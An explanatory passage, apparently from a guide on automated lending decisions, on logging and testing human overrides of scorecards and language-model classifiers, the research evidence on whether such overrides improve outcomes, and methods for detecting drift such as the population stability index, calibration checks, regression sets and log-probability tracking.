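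Strict limits on overrides can also lead staff to use discretion in ways the bank doesn't count. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC warned about staff who help one applicant but not another to improve an application before scoring, or who describe credit information subjectively when they enter it. A loan officer who can't approve a score of 675 might help the applicant find more income to list. The new score then passes, and the bank records no override.

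### What to record for an LLM component

Suppose the model classifies the nurse's explanation as "left voluntarily", and an underwriter changes it to "lost job", which moves her application from refusal to the referral band. A log that records only departures from the final score would not include this override, so the bank has to record it at the model's step. The bank should save the model's original answer, the underwriter's answer, and the versions of the model and prompt.

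The bank also needs to know which cases employees read. If the model classifies 1,000 explanations, and employees read 200 and change 20 of the classifications, the override rate is 10 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 2 percent, which wrongly treats the 800 unread cases as agreement.

The underwriter should choose a specific reason, such as "the letter says the contract ended", and point to the passage that supports it. If many overrides have the same reason, the bank can probably fix the prompt. If one underwriter gives reasons that nobody else uses, the bank should talk to her before changing the prompt.

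The time spent on each case helps the bank interpret a low override rate. An employee who accepts 300 ten-page files in an hour has 12 seconds for each and can't be reading them. Longer times are less informative, since she may have left a file open while doing something else. The bank should use time to decide which cases to recheck, not to measure quality.

The bank should link both the answers employees overrode and those they accepted to what happened later. According to the OCC's bulletin, a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months, and a vendor may have replaced the model by then. For an earlier check, a second employee can classify a random sample from both groups without seeing the previous answers. This shows whether the category was right, but only repayment can show whether the category helps predict risk.

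Since a language model can give different answers for the same file, an employee who dislikes the first answer may be able to rerun it until she gets the one she wants. The final record would then show her agreeing with the model. To find such cases, the bank has to log every run, including the ones whose answers nobody used.

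## Whether human overrides improve decisions

A bank can use a good log to see how often its underwriters override the system and what reasons they give, but not whether the overrides improved the decisions. An underwriter who approves the nurse against the scorecard may know something that isn't on the form, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. She may also be reacting to something irrelevant, such as a bad loan she dealt with that morning. If she lets a refusal stand, she may agree with it or may only be reluctant to contradict the computer. To tell these apart, the bank needs some idea of what would have happened if she had decided the other way.

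### Overrides that add noise or bias

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Half the workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they preferred. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it.

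The researchers then looked at 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after the test arrived. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or hired a red applicant ahead of a green or yellow one. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed for 6 to 7 percent less time. If managers had made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

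The firms could not know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. As a partial substitute, Hoffman and colleagues studied applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over in favour of yellows stayed only 4 percent longer than those yellows, a difference that could have been chance. The comparison may be a little unfair to the managers, since the applicants hired later were perhaps the best of those passed over.

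The data also did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would seem to have ignored the test. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. The managers also did not seem to be choosing faster workers over ones likely to stay longer. Output per hour, recorded for about a quarter of the workers, was no better under managers who made more exceptions.

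In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a similar pattern among bail judges, who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. Judges in the American city they studied received reports with risk scores from a points table, much like a credit scorecard, and a recommendation to release or detain. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

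A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if she is good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. To do this, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, which helped because lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

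Suppose one judge releases 70 percent of her low-scoring defendants, and 14 percent of those she releases get into trouble. For judges who release 80 and 90 percent, the figures are 16 and 18 percent. Extending this trend suggests that about 20 percent would get into trouble if all low-scoring defendants were released. The researchers made such estimates at many scores. Without the rota, they could have concluded only that somewhere between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what they assumed about the jailed defendants.

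An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant accused of a serious violent offence while on release.

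### Information the model lacks

The other 10 percent of the judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. They had similar years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the points table left out. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographics such as race.

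In lending, the best evidence that outside information can help comes from *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019). It reports an experiment with 428 trade lenders, which are firms that let their customers pay later. All used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The others could still depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

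Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13 percent more in the slider group. The gain came mainly from private firms without social media accounts, about which the network probably knew least. Extra discretion made no measurable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. Payment got worse among customers that many lenders competed for. But total orders grew far more in the slider group, so these lenders may have knowingly accepted some late payment in return for sales. Those decisions would look like mistakes if judged by a model trained only to predict late payment.

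Because the slider was assigned at random, the control group showed roughly what would have happened without it, and the researchers did not need to know what happened to each refused customer. But the platform didn't save the slider's movements, so they inferred its use from the difference between the recommended limit and the amount lent. The platform didn't record refusals either, so in one check they treated a customer's disappearance from the data as a refusal, and the results held. The main measure of default was a bill that had just become overdue, which is much less serious than a loss. The researchers also had no pre-registered plan for choosing the subgroups, and one researcher sat on the platform's advisory board. The results are promising, but a lender would want to see them over a full year.

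*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from a Chinese small-business lender. The lender let its model decide alone from 2021 and brought loan officers back in mid-2023, according to a 2026 presentation of the research, *The value of Man in AI and Man*. The officers added more to profits when a decision used soft information, which is hard to put on a form, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

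*Rise of the Machines*, a 2024 randomized experiment comparing human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans, gives a reason for caution about sending difficult cases to people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human results got worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the algorithm's changed little. Overall, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had 6.8 percent fewer defaults. A referral band sends underwriters the applications that are hardest to decide by score. That makes sense if the underwriter can telephone the applicant's employer, but much less if she only rereads the facts already used in the score.

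### How people use advice they can see

Even people with useful information of their own may combine it badly with a machine's information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. At different times, they saw an AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

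Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order follow-up tests only for patients they already suspect of being ill. To avoid missing outcomes, the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess all 324 patients and used their average opinion as the standard. "Accurate" in this study therefore means agreeing with the specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by about 4 percent. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability, and these effects cancelled out.

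Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent evidence although both had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray leads the radiologist and the AI each to estimate a 30 percent chance that a patient has it. If neither has noticed anything else, the combined estimate should stay at 30 percent. A radiologist who treated the AI's opinion as independent evidence and gave it full weight would arrive at 62 percent. With the weights that the researchers estimated, she would arrive at about 40 percent. MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors also treated overlapping signs as independent evidence.

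The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. This is a strong conclusion to draw from an AI built in 2019, and 48 percent of the radiologists improved with its help. But it contradicts the common assumption that showing an expert more information can do no harm.

The radiologists relied on the AI too little, but people can also defer to advice that adds no new information. The economist Albright studied Kentucky bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. In *Who decides?*, an article about this research, McKay (2025) points out that decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. Albright argues that a recommendation reduces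 the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the official advice, whereas a judge who overrode it has to defend the decision alone.

Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

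Lenders may have more success with instructions to staff. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Tian Lu, describes his field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when he encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The officers may have checked facts before deciding whether to disagree. If they just disagreed more often, their improvement would be hard to reconcile with the bail results, since most of the judges' disagreements made things worse.

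### Reviewing a language model's answers

A scorecard gives the underwriter a number, while a language model can also give her a well-written argument for it. Fluent explanations may lead people to accept more wrong answers, but there is still little direct evidence on whether they do.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people who judged answers with access to an AI that was usually right. In one, some participants first had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers. The paper calls it "non-trivial" to give people in this position meaningful help, since they can already do well by agreeing with the AI. If a model classifies 95 of every 100 explanations correctly, for example, an employee who always agrees with it is right 95 percent of the time, and using her own judgment improves decisions only if it makes her right more often than that.

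*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A wrong answer can have all three, so reviewers will probably miss some errors in polished answers. The study did not measure how many more errors people accept when the writing is better.

The effect of explanations probably depends on how hard the answer is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on AI advice in general. In some, explanations made people rely on the AI too much, but they reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than working it out from scratch. If the model classifies the nurse as having lost her job and quotes the sentence saying that her contract ended, an underwriter can check the quote against the letter in seconds. If the model writes three paragraphs on why the nurse is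 a poor risk, the underwriter has to read the whole file to find out what they omit, and on a busy day may judge them by their tone instead.

A bank might ask a second language model to do the checking, but it can't assume that models respond to explanations as people do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments and found that detailed accounts of how a piece of work was done led some AI reviewers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make reviewers miss errors.

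### A human in the loop as a safeguard

Many organisations promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews or approves what the machine decides. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had doubts about this. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more.

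Human overrides may not improve decisions, because reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a bank uses a model to classify 1,000 explanations, and the model gets 50 wrong. The bank pays reviewers to read all 1,000 files. They correct 30 of the errors but also change 28 right answers to wrong ones, so the total falls only from 50 to 48. If they had changed 40 right answers to wrong ones, the total would have risen to 60.

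A named person still needs to be responsible. If the nurse's bank has been misclassifying contract workers for six months, someone should have had the job of finding out and the power to stop it. That person could be the head of lending, who can change the prompt, raise the cutoff or switch the model off. An underwriter who approves files all day can't do any of these things. Putting her name on each decision would blame her for a mistake she has no means to prevent, and Albright's findings suggest she would protect herself by following the model.

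There is still a case for having people read some of the files. A problem takes a year or more to show up in repayment records, while an attentive reader might notice on the first day that applicants have begun hiding instructions in their letters. But the bank can get much of this benefit by having people read a random sample of files slowly instead of hurriedly approving every case.

### Testing overrides by reviewer and by reason

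Underwriters choose which cases to override, so simply comparing those cases with the rest could mislead the bank about whether its overrides help. Randomization can correct for this, as it did in the slider experiment. Each time an underwriter wants to refuse someone who passed the scorecard, software could record the reason and then, in one case out of five chosen at random, approve the loan anyway. After 2,000 such refusals, the bank would have about 400 loans to examine. The table shows invented results, using the earlier figures of $100 earned on a good loan and $2,000 lost on a bad one.

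| Reason for wanting to refuse | Loans made anyway | Went bad | Bad loans among accepted applicants with the same scores | Result of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the underwriter had checked | 200 | 24 (12%) | 3% | −$30,400 |
| Her impression of the applicant | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 3% | +$5,300 |

These underwriters should keep the power to refuse applicants based on facts they have checked. The people they refused on impressions were hardly riskier than anyone else, so those refusals cost the bank money. To test approvals below the cutoff, the bank can compare the loans underwriters chose to approve with loans to randomly chosen applicants who had the same scores. The experiment should exclude cases such as suspected fraud or a debt the applicant plainly couldn't afford.

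Courts and hospitals can often assign cases to staff at random, as the bail court's rota nearly did, and compare results between staff. This lets them test staff decisions without jailing people at random or withholding treatment that a doctor thinks necessary. The comparison takes a lot of cases. The bail judges had about 600 each, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A bank with ten underwriters should therefore be cautious about ranking them on one year's defaults.

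Measuring deference requires a different experiment, because an underwriter who follows a wrong answer leaves no override to examine. The bank can hide the model's answer from a random half of its reviewers. (Agarwal and colleagues instead had each radiologist read some cases with the AI's estimates and some without, which allows for differences in skill.) In the example of 1,000 explanations, reviewers who saw the model's answers corrected 30 of its 50 errors. If reviewers who didn't see them classified 42 of the same 50 correctly, deference would account for 12 missed errors. But if they also got 152 of the other 950 wrong, compared with 28 for reviewers who saw the answers, hiding the model's answer altogether would be a poor remedy. The bank could instead have reviewers record their own category before seeing the model's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance,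 and then recheck the 200 or so files where the two differ.

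## How drift is detected

A bank that tests its scorecard and its underwriters this year can't assume the results will hold next year. Drift, the general name for such changes over time, can begin in three places:

- The cases may change. For example, an advertising campaign might bring in younger applicants with short credit records.
- The relation between the facts and the outcome may change. If hospitals start to close, five years in a nursing job no longer makes default as unlikely as it used to.
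- The component may change. Someone might edit a weight in the scorecard, or a vendor might replace a language model.

Each kind of drift needs its own test. The bank can compare this month's applications with earlier ones straight away, and it can check whether the component has changed by giving it old applications again. But it has to wait to see which loans are repaid before it can tell whether the same facts still predict the same risk. Scorecards stay the same until someone edits them, so lenders have mostly watched for changes in the cases and in what the facts predict.

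When applicants' scores fall, it isn't always obvious whether the applicants are riskier or the meaning of an input has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Suppose a scorecard treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for its marketing. Every applicant now has one more enquiry, and some lose points. They look riskier only because an enquiry no longer means what it did before.

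### The population stability index

To watch for changes in the cases, lenders usually calculate the population stability index (PSI), a number that says how far today's distribution of scores has moved from the one at development. They divide the scores into bands and compare each band's share of applicants now (actual) with its share when they built the scorecard (expected):

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

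Here is the calculation for a lender with three bands, one year and two years after development.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share, year 1 | Adds to PSI | Actual share, year 2 | Adds to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 20% | 0.041 | 15% | 0.104 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 0 | 35% | 0.007 |
| High | 30% | 40% | 0.029 | 50% | 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.07 | 100% | 0.21 |

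A band adds to the PSI whether its share of applicants rises or falls, so changes in different bands never cancel out. The PSI also doesn't show the direction of the change. In year 1, it would also have been 0.07 if a tenth of the applicants had moved from the high band to the low one.

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the lender has to rebuild the scorecard. This lender would do nothing in year 1 and investigate in year 2. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave the thresholds in an example without relating them to the number of cases. According to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018), a high PSI at an American bank may lead to an internal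 investigation or a Federal Reserve audit, yet banks use the thresholds without reference to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

### Why the number of cases matters

Even if nothing has changed, the share of a sample's cases in each band will differ a little from the expected share by chance. The resulting PSI averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bands and 50 cases, that is 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18, which is in the range that calls for an investigation. With 5,000 cases, it is 0.002.

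Potgieter and colleagues simulated the effect a million times for each combination of settings. The table shows how often the PSI reached 0.25 with ten bands.

| Number of cases | No real change | Real change with a true PSI of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

A true PSI of 0.10 should lead to an investigation and not to a new scorecard, so it is a little unfair of them to treat the low figures in the last column as a failure to detect a moderate change. The stronger criticism is that two lenders with the same change in their applicants would get different advice. The one with 50 cases would rebuild its scorecard more often than not, and the one with 500 would almost never do so. Some portfolios at large banks have fewer than 100 borrowers.

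An ordinary significance test has the opposite fault: with large samples, it flags differences too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, 50 percent of 100,000 customers are men at development, and 50.5 percent of another 100,000 are men later. The test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, because chance would produce a difference this large only about 15 times in 10,000. But no sensible lender would rebuild a scorecard over half a percentage point.

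The lender needs to know whether the change is large enough to matter, so Potgieter and colleagues let it choose a tolerable movement, such as 5 percentage points in any band, and calculate a threshold from that and the number of cases and bands. A simpler measure from du Pisanie and colleagues is the overlap, which takes the smaller of the two shares in each band and adds them up. In the three-band example, the overlap is 90 percent in year 1 and 80 percent in year 2. Managers will find these figures easier to understand than PSI values of 0.07 and 0.21. The overlap also works when a band is empty, which makes the PSI infinite, but someone still has to decide how much overlap is enough.

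### Stable scores and failing predictions

The PSI can also be high enough to trigger an alarm when the scorecard is working well, and stay at zero when it is failing. The table below adds invented default rates to the same example.

| Score band | At development: share, default rate | After a campaign for better customers | After a sharp rise in interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30%, 6% | 15%, 6% | 30%, 12% |
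| Middle | 40%, 3% | 35%, 3% | 40%, 6% |
| High | 30%, 1% | 50%, 1% | 30%, 2% |
| Overall default rate | 3.3% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| PSI | – | 0.21 | 0 |

The PSI is high enough after the campaign to require an investigation, although each score still corresponds to the same default risk and the lender has fewer defaults. After the rise in interest rates, the PSI is zero because the same kinds of people are applying, even though twice as many borrowers default in every band.

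A steady total score can also hide changes in the applicants. If they have been in their jobs for less time but earn more, the points they lose on one question may equal those they gain on the other. Lenders therefore calculate the index for each question as well as for the total score.

American subprime mortgages are a costly example of a change in what the facts predict. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied loans from 1997 to 2006, when lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors. The investors received certain facts about each loan, so lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on those facts, even if other information they could have gathered suggested otherwise. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Rajan says the models failed because they ignored lenders' loss of interest in softer information,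 such as how secure a borrower's job was. A given credit score then meant a higher risk than before. The PSI might have given no warning of this, and could even have shown applicants moving into the higher bands.

Checking the predictions themselves takes time, because lenders often define default as three missed payments within 12 months. They can't judge a loan until a year after making it, and for mortgages they may wait two or three years. They also need a lot of loans. If the scorecard predicts that 5 percent of 100 customers will default, the lender expects 5 defaults, but anything from 1 to 9 could be luck. With 10,000 customers it expects 500, and 600 would be clear evidence that the predictions are too low. By the time the lender has a full year's loans with a full year's outcomes, the oldest of those loans are two years old. This delay is the best reason to use the PSI despite its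 faults.

### Calibration drift in hospitals

Hospitals often learn what happened to a patient within days or weeks, so they can check predictions directly. *Perioperative risk scores* explains two checks of calibration. The simpler one compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. The other, the calibration slope, tests whether the predictions are spread out correctly, and should equal 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, the model might predict a risk near 100 percent for a group in which 75 percent of patients have the outcome, and a risk near zero for a group in which 25 percent do.

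EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death soon after heart surgery, is a well-known case of drift. According to *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, its calibration got worse as the mix of patients changed. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* adds other common causes, including changes in medical practice and more accurate measurements. For instance, a better blood test may find a marker at levels the old test missed, so that patients who test positive are less ill on average than before.

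A model can still rank patients well after its probabilities have become inaccurate. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUC near 0.90 on new patients. But its calibration slope was 0.304, and only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 the model predicted. If predicted and actual risk agreed at 50 percent, a slope that low would mean that a predicted risk of 90 percent corresponded to an actual risk of about 66 percent. The new patients came from another place, not a later time, but the lesson for monitoring is the same. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem, and any fixed risk threshold for treatment would have selected the wrong number of patients.

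Simple models may keep their calibration longer. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues. On patients from later periods, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1, while two kinds of model made of many decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The error is small, since at a slope of 0.9 a predicted risk of 90 percent corresponds to an actual risk of about 88 percent. This is a reason to check complex models more often, but the review also cites studies in which logistic regression was badly calibrated, so simple models can't be assumed safe.

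A hospital can sometimes correct drift just by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to recent outcomes without changing how it ranks patients. It can also refit the whole model, but refitting on recent patients alone discards the old data and may fit the model to chance patterns in a small sample. When researchers compared ways of updating EuroSCORE, many of the methods worked about equally well.

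### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The first months of COVID-19 produced a much faster change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The hospitals cancelled planned operations and their patient numbers fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

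The share of patients with alerts rose partly because healthier patients left. If only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to 14 percent. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, which may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, but they point out that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, since many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

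The PSI calculated from these figures is 0.10 if patients are split into only two groups, those with an alert and those without. The change led a hospital to turn the system off, yet it would only just have reached the threshold for an investigation. More score bands might have given a higher figure, but a hospital that monitored its alerts this way would have done better to count the alerts each nurse had to answer.

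### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A useful alert's predictions can look wrong afterwards because clinicians act on them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would get worse without help. Nurses treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 30 cases. Only 10 patients are then recorded as getting worse, so the model seems to have given 90 false alarms when it gave 70.

If the hospital recalibrates the model to these outcomes, the model will rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them. Nurses will then stop treating them early, and 30 in 100 will get worse again. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* gives this as a reason to expect declining performance from T-MACS, a model for early diagnosis of heart problems, because using the model changes both the mix of patients and the link between their test results and their outcomes.

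Lenders have a milder version of the problem. A bank that gives risky customers lower credit limits may prevent some of the defaults it predicted.

Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would give a fair test, but doctors may reasonably refuse once they believe the alerts help. A hospital can instead run the model for a few months before launch and record its predictions without showing them to anyone. After launch, the patients without alerts are still informative, because the model hasn't changed their treatment. If 9 in 900 of them used to get worse and now 27 in 900 do, something has changed, though the cause may be sicker patients rather than a worse model.

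### Counting a language model's answers

A bank can apply the PSI to a language model by using the model's answers as the bands. Suppose the nurse's bank uses a model to sort applicants' explanations for time out of work into five categories. At launch, 35 percent of explanations went into "lost job" and 15 percent into "left voluntarily". This month those two categories have 25 percent each, and the other three haven't changed.

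The PSI is 0.08, so the bank would do nothing under the usual thresholds. But if "left voluntarily" is worth 40 points less, as in the earlier example, about 100 of every 1,000 applicants may now be losing 40 points. With five categories and 1,000 explanations, chance alone would produce a PSI of only about 0.004. The bank should set a much lower threshold for a step like this, based on how much a wrong category harms the applicant.

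The index also can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the applicants, who may really be leaving their jobs more often. And it would be zero if the model had wrongly moved 50 people in each direction between the two categories.

### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The bank can test the component separately from changes in its applicants by keeping a regression set, a fixed collection of old files with correct answers, and rerunning it whenever the prompt or the model changes. The applicants in these files stay the same, so any change in the answers must come from the component.

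*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases whose outcome differs between the old version and the new one. Suppose the bank runs 500 files through both versions and 40 of them, or 8 percent, get a different category. If two runs of the old version disagree on 3 percent of files, the update accounts for the remaining 5 percentage points.

The number of changed outcomes doesn't show whether the update is an improvement. An update that corrects 25 old mistakes and makes 15 new ones raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, but if most of the new mistakes affect nurses on short contracts, the bank's decisions become worse for them. Employees should read all 40 files before the bank accepts the update. *RADE* also warns that the measure misses changes within the same outcome, such as when a model still sends a file to an underwriter but extracts the wrong start date. It recommends also scoring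 the answers for correctness and adding fresh cases, since old files gradually stop resembling new ones.

Comparisons between versions became well known in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of OpenAI's models the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In a test of whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and answered that nearly every number was not prime. This was correct for about half the numbers in the test, but the model would have looked almost perfect on a set with no primes. A bank's regression set likewise needs plenty of files from every category, or an update that always picks the most common one will seem harmless.

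The study compared two versions with different dates in their names, so it did not find a secret change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) is nevertheless among the works that cite it as evidence of changes without a new version. The models in the study have long been unavailable.

Their own proposal is still useful. They would divide the regression set by the harm an error could do and give each part its own pass mark, so that a good average can't hide a serious failure. In their example, a program that writes code must pass more than 95 percent of its logic tests but produce the correct format every time. Format matters as much in lending, because the next step may be a rule that can't process an answer in an unexpected format. They tried the idea by hand with 25 prompts on several Claude models. Results changed more between versions on tasks that required a strict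 data format than on tasks involving databases or passwords. They concede that they chose their pass marks by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many repeated runs are enough.

### Changes without a new version

Testing each new version misses changes the vendor makes between versions. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse while the models stayed the same. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

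Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from a single mistake. Customers' complaints helped the company find it. A bank that reran 500 files in the early weeks would also have missed the problem, because a fault in 0.8 percent of requests would have affected about 4 of them, fewer than the number that change by chance.

More sensitive methods now exist. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and some vendors report the highest of these. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect changes. The researchers sent each model the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one piece of text in reply, and compared the average probabilities over 24 requests with those over the next 24. The probabilities vary a little between requests, but a lasting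 shift in their average means that something has changed. In laboratory tests, this method detected small changes better than asking a hundred algebra questions, and it would cost 14 cents a year instead of $332.

Researchers followed 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced, or nearly one a year for each service. Of these, 34 were in models with published weights, which many companies run for customers. The researchers found none in the 19 OpenAI services, where they would have expected about 6 at the average rate. They could not confirm the changes. Two providers did not reply, and two others refused to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly.

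The method shows only that something has changed, and the cause may just be new hardware. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to investigate, and a bank could use it to decide when to rerun its regression set. It also works only where the vendor reports probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23 percent of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach did so. For services that don't, *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of generated text statistically and suggests that developers share the work of collecting them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make such outside tests cheaper.

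### Employees' checks on new files

A regression set contains only old files, so the bank also needs people to check new ones. Each week, employees could classify 100 random explanations without seeing the model's answers. If the model is normally right 95 percent of the time, they will find about 5 errors. They would find 10 or more by chance in one or two weeks a year, so one bad week doesn't prove there is a problem, but 40 errors in four weeks, instead of the expected 20, would.

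Employees' standards can drift too, so some of the 100 files should be old ones that they classified before.

Together, these checks help the bank work out what has changed.

| What the bank finds | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The shares of the categories move, but answers to the regression set don't | The applicants |
| Answers to the regression set change | The prompt, the model or the vendor's servers |
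| The regression set is steady, but employees find more errors in new files | A kind of letter or applicant that the set doesn't include |
| All of these are steady, but more borrowers default at each score | What the facts now predict about repayment |

### Versions that expire

Vendors let customers pin a version, which means requesting a model by its exact name and date so that a newer one doesn't replace it automatically. This prevents most surprises, but only until the vendor retires that version. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, stopped working on 5 August 2026, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised ones, but may retire preview models after about two weeks. Its list gives GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October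 2026 to 14 January 2027.

Sixty days is enough to rerun a regression set and fix a prompt if the bank already has the set. The bank should store the set itself, because vendors retire tools as well as models. For example, OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's latest interface has also dropped the setting that let customers reduce randomness in the answers, so it is more important to run each file several times.

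Sixty days is far too short to learn whether borrowers will repay. If a bank had approved a loan with the help of Opus 4.1 on the model's first day, the loan's 12-month outcome period would have ended on the day the model became unavailable. A bank that rents a language model may never see a full set of outcomes for any version while that version is still in use.

The bank can partly solve this problem by saving the applicants' letters as well as the categories. It can then have a new model classify the letters from loans made two years ago and immediately count how many loans in each category went bad. As usual, the bank will have no outcomes for applicants who didn't get loans. The new model may also have an unfair advantage on old letters. If its training data include the news that the nurse's hospital closed last year, it may classify her letter using information that wasn't available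 when she applied.

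## Giving reasons for an individual decision

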